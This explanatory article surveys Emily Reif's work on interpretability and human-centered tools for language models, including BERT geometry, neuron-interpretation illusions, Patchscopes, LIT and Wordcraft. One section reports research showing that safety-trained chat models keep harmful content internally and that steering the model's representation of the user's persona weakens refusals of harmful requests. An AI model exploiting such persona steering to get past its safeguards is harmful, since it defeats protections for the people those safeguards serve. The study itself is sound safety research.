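# Emily Reif's research on interactive tools for understanding language models

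## Emily Reif, Google's PAIR team and the concepts behind the work

Emily Reif is a computer scientist who builds interactive tools for understanding machine-learning models, especially language models, which process and produce text. Reif was a software engineer on Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team and is now a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington. Reif's work combines interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, including what its internal numbers represent, with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design for them.

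In *Emily Reif*, a profile on Google's research site, Reif wrote, "I make tools for researchers, students, laypeople and other end users". The tools were meant to help these people understand the models that had become common in their lives. This describes her job rather than a research agenda. The papers were joint work, and other people led many of them, so calling the work a program means reading a common purpose into it.

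### From Google to the University of Washington

*Emily Reif*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists papers starting in 2016 with the Embedding Projector, a tool for viewing the lists of numbers inside machine-learning models. Reif was then at Brown University. In 2019, Reif and Google colleagues presented three projects: SMILY, an image-search tool for pathologists; Waterfall of Meaning, an art installation; and a study of the geometry of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that turns text into lists of numbers. After that, Reif worked mostly on language models. This work includes the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT, 2020) for debugging models, LLM Comparator (2024) for comparing two models' answers, and a 2024 study of harmful content that persists inside safety-trained models. Reif also co-wrote, with 66 others, the paper on PaLM, a large Google language model from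 2022.

Reif co-authored two studies, both first released in 2023, about the text that models learn from. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models from scratch on text that differed in age, filtering and source. Models performed worse when their training text and test text differed in age, even after further training, and filtering involved a trade-off between benchmark scores and the risk of toxic output. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common assumption that a model does better on tasks whose text resembles its training text. The assumption held for multilingual datasets, but on other benchmarks the similarity measures did not correlate with accuracy or with each other.

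By 2026 Reif had moved to the University of Washington. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, which displays many model outputs at once. Reif is first author, and the co-authors are Claire Yang, Jared Hwang, Deniz Nazar, Noah A. Smith and Jeff Heer. All six are at the university, and Smith is also at the Allen Institute for AI. An Amazon AI PhD Fellowship supports Reif. According to the University of Washington's *Amazon launches AI PhD fellowship program with UW* (2025), the fellowship funds tuition, stipends and fees, and each fellow has a senior Amazon scientist as a contact. The paper's acknowledgements include Adam Pearce, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas from Reif's earlier team, all co-authors of the BERT study.

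### What PAIR meant by a human-centered approach

Wattenberg and Viégas announced PAIR in July 2017. A Google interview, *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*, names the designer and researcher Jess Holbrook as a third founder. In the announcement, *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) set out to study the "human side" of AI and divided the work by user. Engineers and researchers needed tools and teaching materials. Domain experts, such as doctors and farmers, needed systems that would help them do their jobs. Everyday users needed machine learning that did not exclude them. Their central claim was that AI would be more useful if its makers had people in mind from the start. Wattenberg and Viégas also promised open-source software as well as papers, and that same day they released two tools for inspecting training data.

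In *We are Designers*, on its own site, Google PAIR later called for machine learning to be "participatory", meaning that the communities it affects should have a part in it. Viégas told Google's interviewer that the aim was for people to have "the right level of trust" in these systems, and that mathematical measures of accuracy were not enough once a system affected people's lives. For example, users did not know why they should believe a Google Flights alert about when to buy a ticket, so the designers added a graph of past prices. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *People + AI Research (PAIR)* quotes Viégas as wanting "user needs and societal values" in both the design and the evaluation of systems.

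Statements this broad would fit almost any software with a screen. To be of use they have to come down to features that evidence can confirm or fail to confirm, and three seem fair to the founders' words:

- The intended users take part in the design of a tool.
- People can put their own questions to a model, with their own inputs, and do not only follow prepared examples.
- Somebody tests with such people whether the tool helps them to understand or do something.

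PAIR's founders did not publish this as a checklist. The point about people's own questions, in particular, is an inference from what they said about participation and from how the tools work.

### Inside a language model, with one sentence

A language model given the sentence "By the river, she sat on the bank." first splits it into **tokens**, the units of text it operates on. Many tokens are whole words, but others are fragments. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one version of the Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", and that each model splits text in its own way. If every word and punctuation mark in the example is one token, the sentence has ten.

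The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, called an **embedding**. The numbers work like coordinates. Two numbers locate a point on a map, and several hundred locate a point in a space that nobody can picture but where distances and directions still make sense. The embeddings pass through a stack of **layers**, stages of computation that each revise every list, partly by using the lists for other tokens. "Bank" starts with the same stored list as it would in a sentence about loans, but in later layers its numbers can reflect the earlier word "river". In BERT, a token can draw on words on both sides of it, whereas in the text-generating models that Lincroft and colleagues describe, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

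In this literature, a **neuron** is one coordinate of these lists, and its value for a given token is its activation. (Some researchers, including Lincroft and colleagues, use "activation" for the whole list at one layer and position.) If coordinate 212 is high for "river", "bank" and "shore", a researcher might think it represents water, though three words are weak evidence.

A more systematic check is to train a **probe**, a simple classifier or transformation, on a model's internal numbers to see whether they carry a given kind of information. For "bank", a researcher could collect several hundred sentences, label each use as "river" or "money", and record the word's embedding x at one layer. Training then finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive for rivers and negative for money. If the rule also works on new sentences, the layer encodes the distinction,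 and a flat boundary through the embedding space can separate the two meanings. This does not show that the model uses the distinction. Testing that requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the internal numbers and checks whether the output changes.

Plotting embeddings requires **dimensionality reduction**, which turns hundreds of coordinates into two or three. Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the points along the directions in which they spread out most. Another common method, t-SNE, uses a nonlinear mapping designed to keep close neighbors close. Both methods lose information, so two uses of "bank" can appear side by side on the screen but be far apart in the full space.

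The remaining terms concern output. A **prompt** is the text that a person gives a model to obtain an output. With the prompt "By the river, she sat on the", a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. **Sampling** means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. **Temperature**, written T, controls how much the draws vary. If s is the score of a token, its probability is

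p = exp(s/T) / (the sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens).

Suppose only three continuations are possible: "bank" with score 2, "grass" with score 1 and "bench" with score 0. The model picks "bank" 67% of the time at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model picks "bank" every time. The same prompt therefore has a range of possible answers, called its output distribution, and a person who reads one answer has seen only one sample from it.

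### Three early projects

The Embedding Projector came out eight months before PAIR launched, so the team's way of working predates the PAIR name. For *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) began by informally interviewing engineers and researchers at Google and looking at the tools they already used. Three needs came up repeatedly: inspecting a point's nearest neighbors, seeing the overall shape of the data and its clusters, and finding meaningful directions. The tool offered PCA and t-SNE for seeing the overall shape, and it listed the neighbors of any point a user clicked.

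The Projector's method for exploring directions was less common. The user types two search terms, and the program averages the points whose labels match each term, then uses the difference between the two averages as an axis. With a few thousand sentences about banks, a researcher could enter "river" and "money" and see where every other sentence falls between them. Users could load any data and choose any two terms, so they could explore their own questions. The team tried it on a set of short email phrases and found a surprisingly regular relationship between those ending in a period and those ending in an exclamation point. Smilkov and colleagues did not test whether the tool helped people understand their models better, and they did not report how many interviews they conducted. Wattenberg's page *Machine Learning* does give an example of the tool's use in research. Google researchers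 used the Projector as "a kind of scientific instrument" and found hints that a translation model represented meaning independently of language. Other groups have kept working on such viewers. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), an open-source tool, draws millions of points and aims to remove the tedious work of loading data.

Waterfall of Meaning presented the same idea of an axis to the public. PAIR made it for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London, and Reif was one of seven people on the team. The Barbican Centre's *How machines absorb human associations between words* explains that the team computed embeddings for thousands of words and projected them onto an area of three by six meters. The words flowed down across axes such as male to female or cheap to expensive, and the place where a word crossed an axis showed where it fell between the extremes. "Nurses" almost always landed on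 the female side, and "bagels", for no clear reason, came out as weak. The team was interested in the biases that models pick up from human writing. However, the team chose the axes, and the artwork included no test of what visitors took away from it.

SMILY is the early project with the most evidence behind it. Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, often to diagnose cancer, and when they are unsure, they look for similar cases. SMILY compares the embedding of a new image with those of stored images and returns the closest matches. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019), which lists Reif fifth of fourteen authors, tested how well this search works. For prostate images, at least one of the top five results showed the right tissue feature 62% of the time, compared with 44% for an older method and 28% for random picks. SMILY's neural network was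 trained on ordinary photographs of people, animals and objects, with no pathology images.

Doctors mean different things by "similar" from one case to the next. To address this difficulty in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues met with three pathologists about every other week for several months, at first using paper cut-outs of search results. The pathologists wanted to tell the system which features mattered, so the team gave them three ways to do it: crop a region, pick good examples from the results, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands. To build the slider, pathologists marked which images contained the concept, and a probe, in this case a linear classifier, learned to separate those images from others. The direction V, perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane, represents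 the concept. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the search point from q to q + 0.5V, and the system fetches the neighbors of the new point. About twenty labeled images were enough to find a direction close to the one found with the full set.

To test the sliders, pathologists rated how strongly the wanted concept was present in search results, without knowing which results had been refined with a slider. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without. Twelve other pathologists then each examined six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a plain ranked list. They rated the images SMILY found as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and reported less effort with it, and all twelve preferred SMILY. They also used the tools in ways the designers had not planned, to test how the algorithm behaved and to work out whether a mistake was the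 algorithm's or their own.

This work has all three features of the human-centered approach, unlike the Projector or the Waterfall. Trust increased, with ratings of the system's capability rising from 4.7 to 6, but diagnostic accuracy showed no significant change. Cai and colleagues say that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial. Viégas's stated aim was the right level of trust, and the study, with twelve doctors and six images each, was too small to establish whether the extra trust was deserved.

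## Experiments on what language models represent internally

SMILY's sliders worked because a direction in an embedding space can stand for a concept that doctors recognize. Between 2019 and 2024, Reif took part in three studies of whether the internal numbers of language models have a similarly readable structure. The first found a good deal of structure in BERT, but the second found that some of the apparent structure depended on which sentences the researchers examined.

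### The geometry of BERT

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT arranges grammar and meaning in its embedding space. Andy Coenen, Reif and Ann Yuan contributed equally, and the NeurIPS conference version lists Reif first (Reif, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). BERT predates today's chatbots, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

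In the paper, Reif and her coauthors set out to explain a puzzling result from earlier work on BERT. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. In "By the river, she sat on the bank", the root is "sat". "She", "by" and "on" hang from it, and "bank" hangs from "on". The tree distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "she" and "bank" are three links apart. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had trained a probe that transformed BERT's embeddings so that distances between words reflected tree distances. The puzzle was that the tree distance matched the square of the ordinary distance between the transformed embeddings.

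Coenen and colleagues explained geometrically why the squared distance between two words can equal the number of links between them in a tree. If "sat" is at (0, 0) and two of its children, "she" and "on", are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each child is one unit from the root, matching the one link between them. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the children is 1² + 1² = 2, and they are two links apart. The third child, "by", lies one unit from "sat" in a third perpendicular direction, and "bank" lies one unit from "on" in a fourth. The path from "she" to "bank" then has three perpendicular unit steps, so the squared distance is 3. The construction works for any tree, and a tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions.

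Ordinary distance cannot match the distances in a tree once a root has three children. If "sat" is the root and "she", "on" and "by" are its children, each child must be 1 from "sat" and 2 from every other child. Two points that are both 1 from "sat" and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, in a straight line. "On" and "by" would therefore both have to be directly opposite "she", which puts them at the same point, 0 apart instead of 2. Google PAIR pointed out in a companion note that every tree that branches contains this configuration.

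The team also proved that for any power below 2, some tree will not fit. With a power of 1.5, for example, a root can have four children but not five, because every pair of children has to be more than a right angle apart, which leaves no room for a fifth. Powers above 2 also work, so 2 is the smallest power that suits every tree. A network might end up with the square because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so giving each link its own random direction produces roughly the right layout.

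All this makes the squared rule less surprising, but it does not explain how BERT came to follow it. BERT also follows it only loosely. In a perfect layout all links would have the same length, but in BERT the average length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Google PAIR suggested that BERT might be encoding something beyond the plain tree, or that the differences might come from non-grammatical features such as the distance between words in the sentence.

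Coenen and colleagues also looked for grammar in BERT's attention weights, which determine how much a word's embedding draws on each of the other words when a layer updates it. For every pair of words, they collected the weights from the whole model into one list and trained linear classifiers on the lists. One classifier predicted whether two words had a direct grammatical link and was right 85.8% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. The other predicted which of 30 relations linked the words and was right 71.9% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common relation would score about 12%. It identified 97% of the objects of prepositions but only 8% of the auxiliary verbs. As with any probe, these results do not show that BERT uses the information.

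To study word meaning, the team first built a visualization tool, released as Context Atlas, in which a user types any word. The program retrieves 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing the word, obtains BERT's embedding of it in each one, and plots the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, another method of dimensionality reduction. The map of "die" had well-separated clusters for three meanings of the word. One cluster also had a kind of scale related to the number of people dying. A second companion note by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, describes a map of "class" with separate regions for social classes, school classes and class-action lawsuits. They also found that in the earliest layer, the embeddings of a word with one meaning, such as "happy", formed a spiral ordered by the word's position in the sentence.

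These maps prompted two sets of measurements. The first tested whether the clusters matched word senses. The team averaged the embeddings for each labeled sense of a word, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This simple method had an F1 score of 71.1 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of the method's answers that are right with the share of all right answers it finds). Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8, and an earlier model called ELMo had scored 70.1. So BERT's embeddings clearly separate senses, although the gain over ELMo was small.

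The second set of measurements examined how position in the space could encode meaning as well as grammar. Each may have had its own subspace, a smaller set of directions within the full space. To look for a subspace of meaning, the team trained a probe to pull uses with the same sense together and compared it with a random transformation of the same size. The trained probe scored 71.5% and the random transformation 70.5% with 512 dimensions, 71.2% and 69.6% with 128, and 65.3% and 61.0% with 16. The trained probe did better at every size, but the random transformation kept most of the information until the number of dimensions became small. This is modest evidence for a special subspace, and Coenen and colleagues presented the separation of grammar from meaning as a conjecture.

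Their last experiment tested whether context moves a word's embedding in a predictable way. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The word's final-layer embedding was closer to the wrong sense 2.43% of the time in the separate sentences and 8.23% of the time in the joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so the competing sense caused the increase, not the extra length. The team concluded that a word's embedding in BERT takes on meaning from neighboring words even across a boundary where a human reader would keep the senses apart.

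### An interpretability illusion

Reif and five of her six coauthors on the geometry paper later worked with Tolga Bolukbasi on a more skeptical paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which lists Reif fifth of seven authors. They wanted to learn what individual neurons in BERT represent. They used a common method, which is to run many sentences through the model, pick out those that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what those sentences have in common.

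Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to a clear pattern in each of three datasets, but the pattern was different each time. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, they described events and opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron represented song titles.

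To find out how common this was, team members examined sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the embedding space, and some random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not which kind of set it was.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed | Neither found one |
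|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Neurons looked no more meaningful than random directions, which suggests that they are not the model's own units of meaning. The patterns also changed with the data, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

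The samples were small. With 25 neurons, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from 61% to 91%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. The judgments were also subjective. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets, and the six annotators' averages ranged from about 0.5 patterns per set to more than 1.5.

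Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes:

- Each dataset covers its own narrow region of the embedding space. A linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy, so the sentences lying furthest in a given direction come from a different place in each dataset.
- BERT puts similar sentences near each other. The top sentences in any direction are often neighbors, and neighbors tend to share a topic whether or not the direction means anything.
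- People see patterns that are not there.

The team found some direct evidence for the second cause. They measured how closely the top sentences resembled a group of near neighbors, and this score averaged 0.026 for directions that seemed meaningful and 0.010 for those that did not. The illusion persisted after the team removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora questions, so it was not confined to a few odd sentences.

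The paper found evidence that some directions in BERT are meaningful. In 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. In any single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs. Most apparent meanings therefore held only in particular datasets, and the paper recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

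A later dispute concerned a different problem that was also called an "illusion". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that changing a model's internal numbers within a subspace can alter its output through a normally inactive pathway, giving researchers a false idea of where the model stores a piece of information. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label and saw these effects as facts about how networks work.

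Researchers now often study the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands or more. Another language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label for it, so the labels can suffer from the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues described. Recent studies have tested for similar problems, though none repeats the BERT experiment.

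Some studies test whether a feature responds to the kind of text its top examples suggest. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's examples, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that looked clear by the usual measure, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that one feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", did not generalize to shifted data.

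Language can matter more, as Karne (2026) found in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. The study tested Gemma 3, an open Google model, on the same 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. In the deepest layer tested, features with labels about content failed to respond to 7.3% of English paraphrases but 30.1% of Serbian versions. Karne had selected features that responded to both the English and the Russian, which exaggerates the gap. That bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, where features missed 34.6% of sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6% of the same sentences in Latin letters. This failure is milder than neuron 221's, since the labels were usually right about the top examples and often right elsewhere, but nothing in them indicated where they would fail.

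Sparse autoencoders have also produced results like the one for random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came similarly close on other standard tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported that autoencoders can get surprisingly similar scores on trained language models and on ones with random weights. As with BERT, features that look meaningful are weak evidence that researchers have found the units the model uses.

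### Having a model describe its own representations

Probes can detect only categories that a researcher chose beforehand, and top examples leave the interpretation to the reader. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed using the model's ability to write. Reif was not an author of that paper but helped explain the method to the public.

Patchscopes involves two runs of a model. In the first, the researcher gives the model a text such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saves the embedding of "Wales" at some layer. In the second, the researcher gives it a different prompt, which lists several names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's embedding with the saved one and lets the model continue writing. Since the second prompt does not mention Diana, a correct description must draw on the saved embedding or on what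 the model can guess from it. Repeating this with embeddings from successive layers shows how an interpretation develops. For the last word of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

The method needs no labeled training data. It did significantly better than probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five others. Ghandeharioun and colleagues noted that the model keeps computing after the replacement and may add information that was not in the embedding. A correct description therefore shows that the model can recover a fact from an embedding, but not that the embedding contains the whole fact.

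*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) presents Patchscopes in a public interactive article, with Reif as fourth of seven authors. Readers can step through the layers for various people, countries and television shows and watch the descriptions change. They can also compare Patchscopes with probes. Patchscopes did better in the early layers on seven of eight tasks, but probes overtook it in some later layers on four. Readers choose from prepared examples, whereas Context Atlas accepted any word, so the article is better suited to learning the method than to investigating one's own question. The code is public for readers who want to do more.

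Later work has raised doubts about what such descriptions show. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) points out that testing every layer gives Patchscopes many chances to produce the right answer. On one dataset, a model given the same number of attempts but no internal numbers produced a very similar pattern of scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes related work by Gong and colleagues, who found that familiar word associations can override what the transferred embedding holds and developed a correction for this bias. A fluent description can therefore mislead in much the same way as ten similar sentences, and it needs to be compared with what the model would have written without the internal numbers.

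### User personas and latent misalignment

The third study applied these methods to safety. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and *Who's asking?* (2024) investigated what this training changes inside a model. Asma Ghandeharioun and Ann Yuan led the work, and Reif was fourth of six authors. The study mainly examined Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, with preliminary checks on Google's Gemma 7B.

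The team first found that even when the model refused, its internal representations often still contained harmful content, which the team calls **latent misalignment**. Safety training seemed to have added safeguards without removing that content. The team also showed that it is possible to bypass these safeguards.

The second finding was that whether a model refuses a request depends on the user persona, which is the model's internal representation of what kind of person the user is. Changing the persona had more effect than directly trying to change the model's tendency to refuse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues considered this dependence a problem, because the decision to answer a dangerous request should not depend on the user's apparent character. About a tenth of the requests turned out to be harmless, and changing the persona had much less effect on those.

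To see why personas affect refusal, the team used Patchscopes to have the model describe the requests and the motives behind them. The descriptions were more charitable under personas that made refusal less likely. The doubts about Patchscopes apply less strongly here than elsewhere. The team kept the second prompt the same across personas, so the model's general habits of phrasing cannot easily explain the differences between descriptions. They also checked the result with a simpler measure, the relative probability of "good" and "bad" as the next word about the user's motives, and found the same pattern.

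For the third finding, the team computed a direction in the embedding space for each persona, much as SMILY had one for fused glands, and another for refusal. They compared each persona's direction with the refusal direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The personas with the largest effects on refusal tended to have directions close to the refusal direction. In the abstract and the list of contributions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that geometry can predict a persona's effect, but elsewhere in the introduction they say that such measures "could be predictive". The more cautious claim fits the evidence better, because the pattern comes from a limited set of personas and some of the similarity between directions reflected the wording of the examples used to compute them.

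The measurements also have limits. The team tested 100 requests from a single collection, and another language model judged the responses, counting one as unsafe if it began to answer the request or showed willingness to. This measures failure to refuse, not whether an answer would have helped anyone do harm. Human raters agreed only moderately, at 0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and adding the automatic judge lowered the figure to 0.378. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues left to future work whether the findings hold for other models. As with neuron 221, a persona direction computed from one set of examples and tested on one set of requests may behave differently on others.

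## Tools tested by demonstration and with small groups of users

Checking a pattern on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended after their work on neuron 221, is slow if every check needs new code. From 2020 onward, Reif and others at Google built tools that let people do such checks in a web browser. Most of these tools work with a model's inputs and outputs rather than its internal numbers. The evidence that they help consists of examples the developers worked through themselves and studies with six to thirty people, and it is mostly weaker than the measurements on BERT.

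### Debugging a model with LIT

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) is for people who want to know why their trained language model made a prediction, where it performs badly and what happens when the input changes. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) presented it in *The Language Interpretability Tool*. Reif is listed tenth of eleven authors, but the nine names after the two lead authors are in alphabetical order, so the position reveals little about who did what.

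In one of their three case studies, a user tests whether a version of BERT that labels film reviews as positive or negative can handle negation. The user loads labeled reviews, searches for "not" and gets 56 sentences. LIT's metrics table shows that the model labeled all 56 correctly. The model could still have been right for bad reasons, so the user selects one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map then shades each word by its estimated effect on the prediction. LIT can estimate this effect with methods such as LIME, which hides different words and fits a simple formula to the changes in the model's score. In this review, the map shows "not" and "ultimate" as important.

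When the user then removes "not", the model's prediction becomes strongly positive. When the user restores "not" and changes "ultimate" to "worst", the prediction is mildly positive. Both results fit the meaning of the edited sentences, so the model does seem to use the negation. The edits are better evidence than the salience map because they change the input and measure the effect. But the user made only two edits to one sentence, and even a perfect score on 56 reviews is compatible with an error rate of about 5% on similar ones.

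Another case starts from a mistake instead of correct predictions. A model that summarizes news articles wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook had been replaced as captain "by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples whose embeddings were closest to the model's at that point. They contained the word "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, which suggests that the model had picked up a stock phrase. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Tenney and colleagues did not edit the article and did not report retraining the model without those examples.

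The third case concerns a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The team looked at sentences in which the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation that is less than 25% female. The model was right 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% with female ones.

In all three cases, the people using LIT were its developers. The cases show that the tool can help find real problems, but they don't show that a newcomer would find them or that using LIT is faster than writing a script. In 2020 the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once. Google has since renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool and extended it to images and tables.

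### Rewriting text in any style

Style transfer means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its meaning. Earlier systems needed examples of each style, often many. In *A Recipe For Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2021), Reif, Daphne Ippolito and four colleagues asked whether a model could work from only a description of the style, such as "more melodramatic". Reif and Ippolito contributed equally and are listed first.

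They compared three kinds of prompt:

- A **zero-shot** prompt contains only the sentence and the request. The model may then reply with something other than a rewrite, such as a compliment on the user's writing.
- A **few-shot** prompt first shows several rewrites in the desired style. This works better, but somebody has to write new examples for every style.
- An **augmented zero-shot** prompt shows rewrites in several other styles and then asks for the new one.

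Each example in the augmented prompt consists of an original sentence, a request and a finished rewrite. In one example from *Wordcraft*, a 2021 paper by Coenen, Davis and colleagues on a story editor with a rewriting feature, the original is "they asked loudly, over the sound of the train", the request is to make it more intense, and the rewrite is "they yelled aggressively, over the clanging of the train". The user's own sentence and request follow several such examples, and the prompt ends where the rewrite should begin. The examples show the model the task and the format without specifying the style, so the same set can be used for any request.

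To test the method, the team took 50 sentences from amateur stories and six requests, including "more comic", "include a metaphor" and "include the word 'balloon'". They compared four versions for each sentence and request: one from the augmented prompt, one from a zero-shot prompt, a plain paraphrase by the model and one written by the researchers. Three raters from a group of six professionals judged each version on how well it matched the requested style, whether it kept the original meaning and how fluent it was, for a total of 3,600 ratings. The augmented prompt scored almost as high as the human versions on all three criteria. It failed to give a valid answer 0.6% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the zero-shot prompt.

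The improvement in valid answers is convincing, but the near-tie with humans is less so, because the researchers wrote the human versions, not professional writers. The model's plain paraphrases also scored high for "more formal" and "more melodramatic", although nobody had asked for either, so part of its success with those styles came from its default way of writing. It also added material, with the originals averaging 66 characters and the augmented rewrites 107, and the raters had instructions not to penalize changes in meaning that the request required.

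A separate test on restaurant and business reviews shows the same trade-off. The task was to make positive reviews negative or negative reviews positive, and a classifier checked the results. The dialogue version of Google's LaMDA model succeeded 90.6% of the time with the augmented prompt, compared with 59.1% with a zero-shot prompt and 94.3% with five examples of the target style. On BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human-written answers, the augmented prompt scored 10.4, while two systems trained for the task scored about 55. Reif and colleagues attributed the low BLEU score to the extra information and acknowledged that trained systems give finer control.

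They also wanted to know what rewrites people would request if they could ask for anything. Thirty members of a creative writing group wrote short stories in an editor with a "rewrite as" box and made 333 requests, including "to be less diabolical" and "to be about mining". Few of the requests would have been in a fixed menu of styles.

### Wordcraft and its critics

Coenen and colleagues, including Reif as one of five equal contributors, used the Wordcraft editor to explore what a writer could do with a single language model. The writer starts with a blank page and can ask for a continuation at the cursor, or select a phrase and ask for a replacement, more detail or a rewrite in a named style. The program puts the story into a prompt with examples of the requested task and offers several suggestions.

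When the team asked Meena, the chat model behind the first version, to fill a gap in a story with four words but gave it no examples, it sometimes commented on the story instead, for instance by asking why the man needed the four words. With examples in the prompt, it suggested usable phrases, though not always of the right length. Small changes in wording still greatly affected quality, and smaller models trained specifically to fill gaps tended to do better. *The Case for a Single Model that can Both Generate Continuations* (Ippolito, Dugan and colleagues, 2022, with Reif third of six authors) found that models trained from the start to fill gaps could also continue a text, while models trained only to continue could not do both.

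A second paper titled *Wordcraft* (Yuan, Coenen and colleagues, 2022) reported a user study. Reif was the third of its four authors. Participants wrote short stories with and without the tool. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the model could discuss a story, carry out requests that writers phrased in their own words, and help writers who were stuck. These findings do not address the quality of the finished stories.

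Professional writers were harder to please. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, which Reif did not co-author, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) commissioned 13 published authors to write stories of 1,000 to 1,500 words over eight weeks, using a version of Wordcraft that ran on LaMDA. The writers kept journals and gave two interviews each. Many liked the tool for brainstorming, and some did best when they dropped their own plans and followed its suggestions.

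Their main complaint was the model's bland default voice, which nearly all of them noticed and several compared to that of a novice fan-fiction writer. The suggestions also relied on clichés. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas tried to write a romance between two women, the model kept proposing a male character or turning the conversation to friendship. Robin Sloan wondered why anyone would use a tool to add details that the writer might have thought of anyway. The model also handled requests inconsistently. A rewrite in the style of Gertrude Stein worked fairly well, but one in the style of Franz Kafka did not.

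Some of the problems writers had with Wordcraft came from its prompts. Several of the built-in examples featured a character named Sarah, and the model suggested a Sarah for every participant's story. The writers could not see the examples, so they could not tell why. Experienced users asked to view and edit the full prompt, which fits PAIR's idea of participation.

Ippolito and colleagues had no comparison group and tested only one model, which is now long out of date. It could take in only 1,024 tokens, so it lost track of longer stories. Newer models can handle stories of that length, but the blandness may be harder to fix. The researchers suggested that the blandness came partly from training on ordinary internet text and partly from training the model to be safe and sensible, since one writer found the model very reluctant to depict people being mean.

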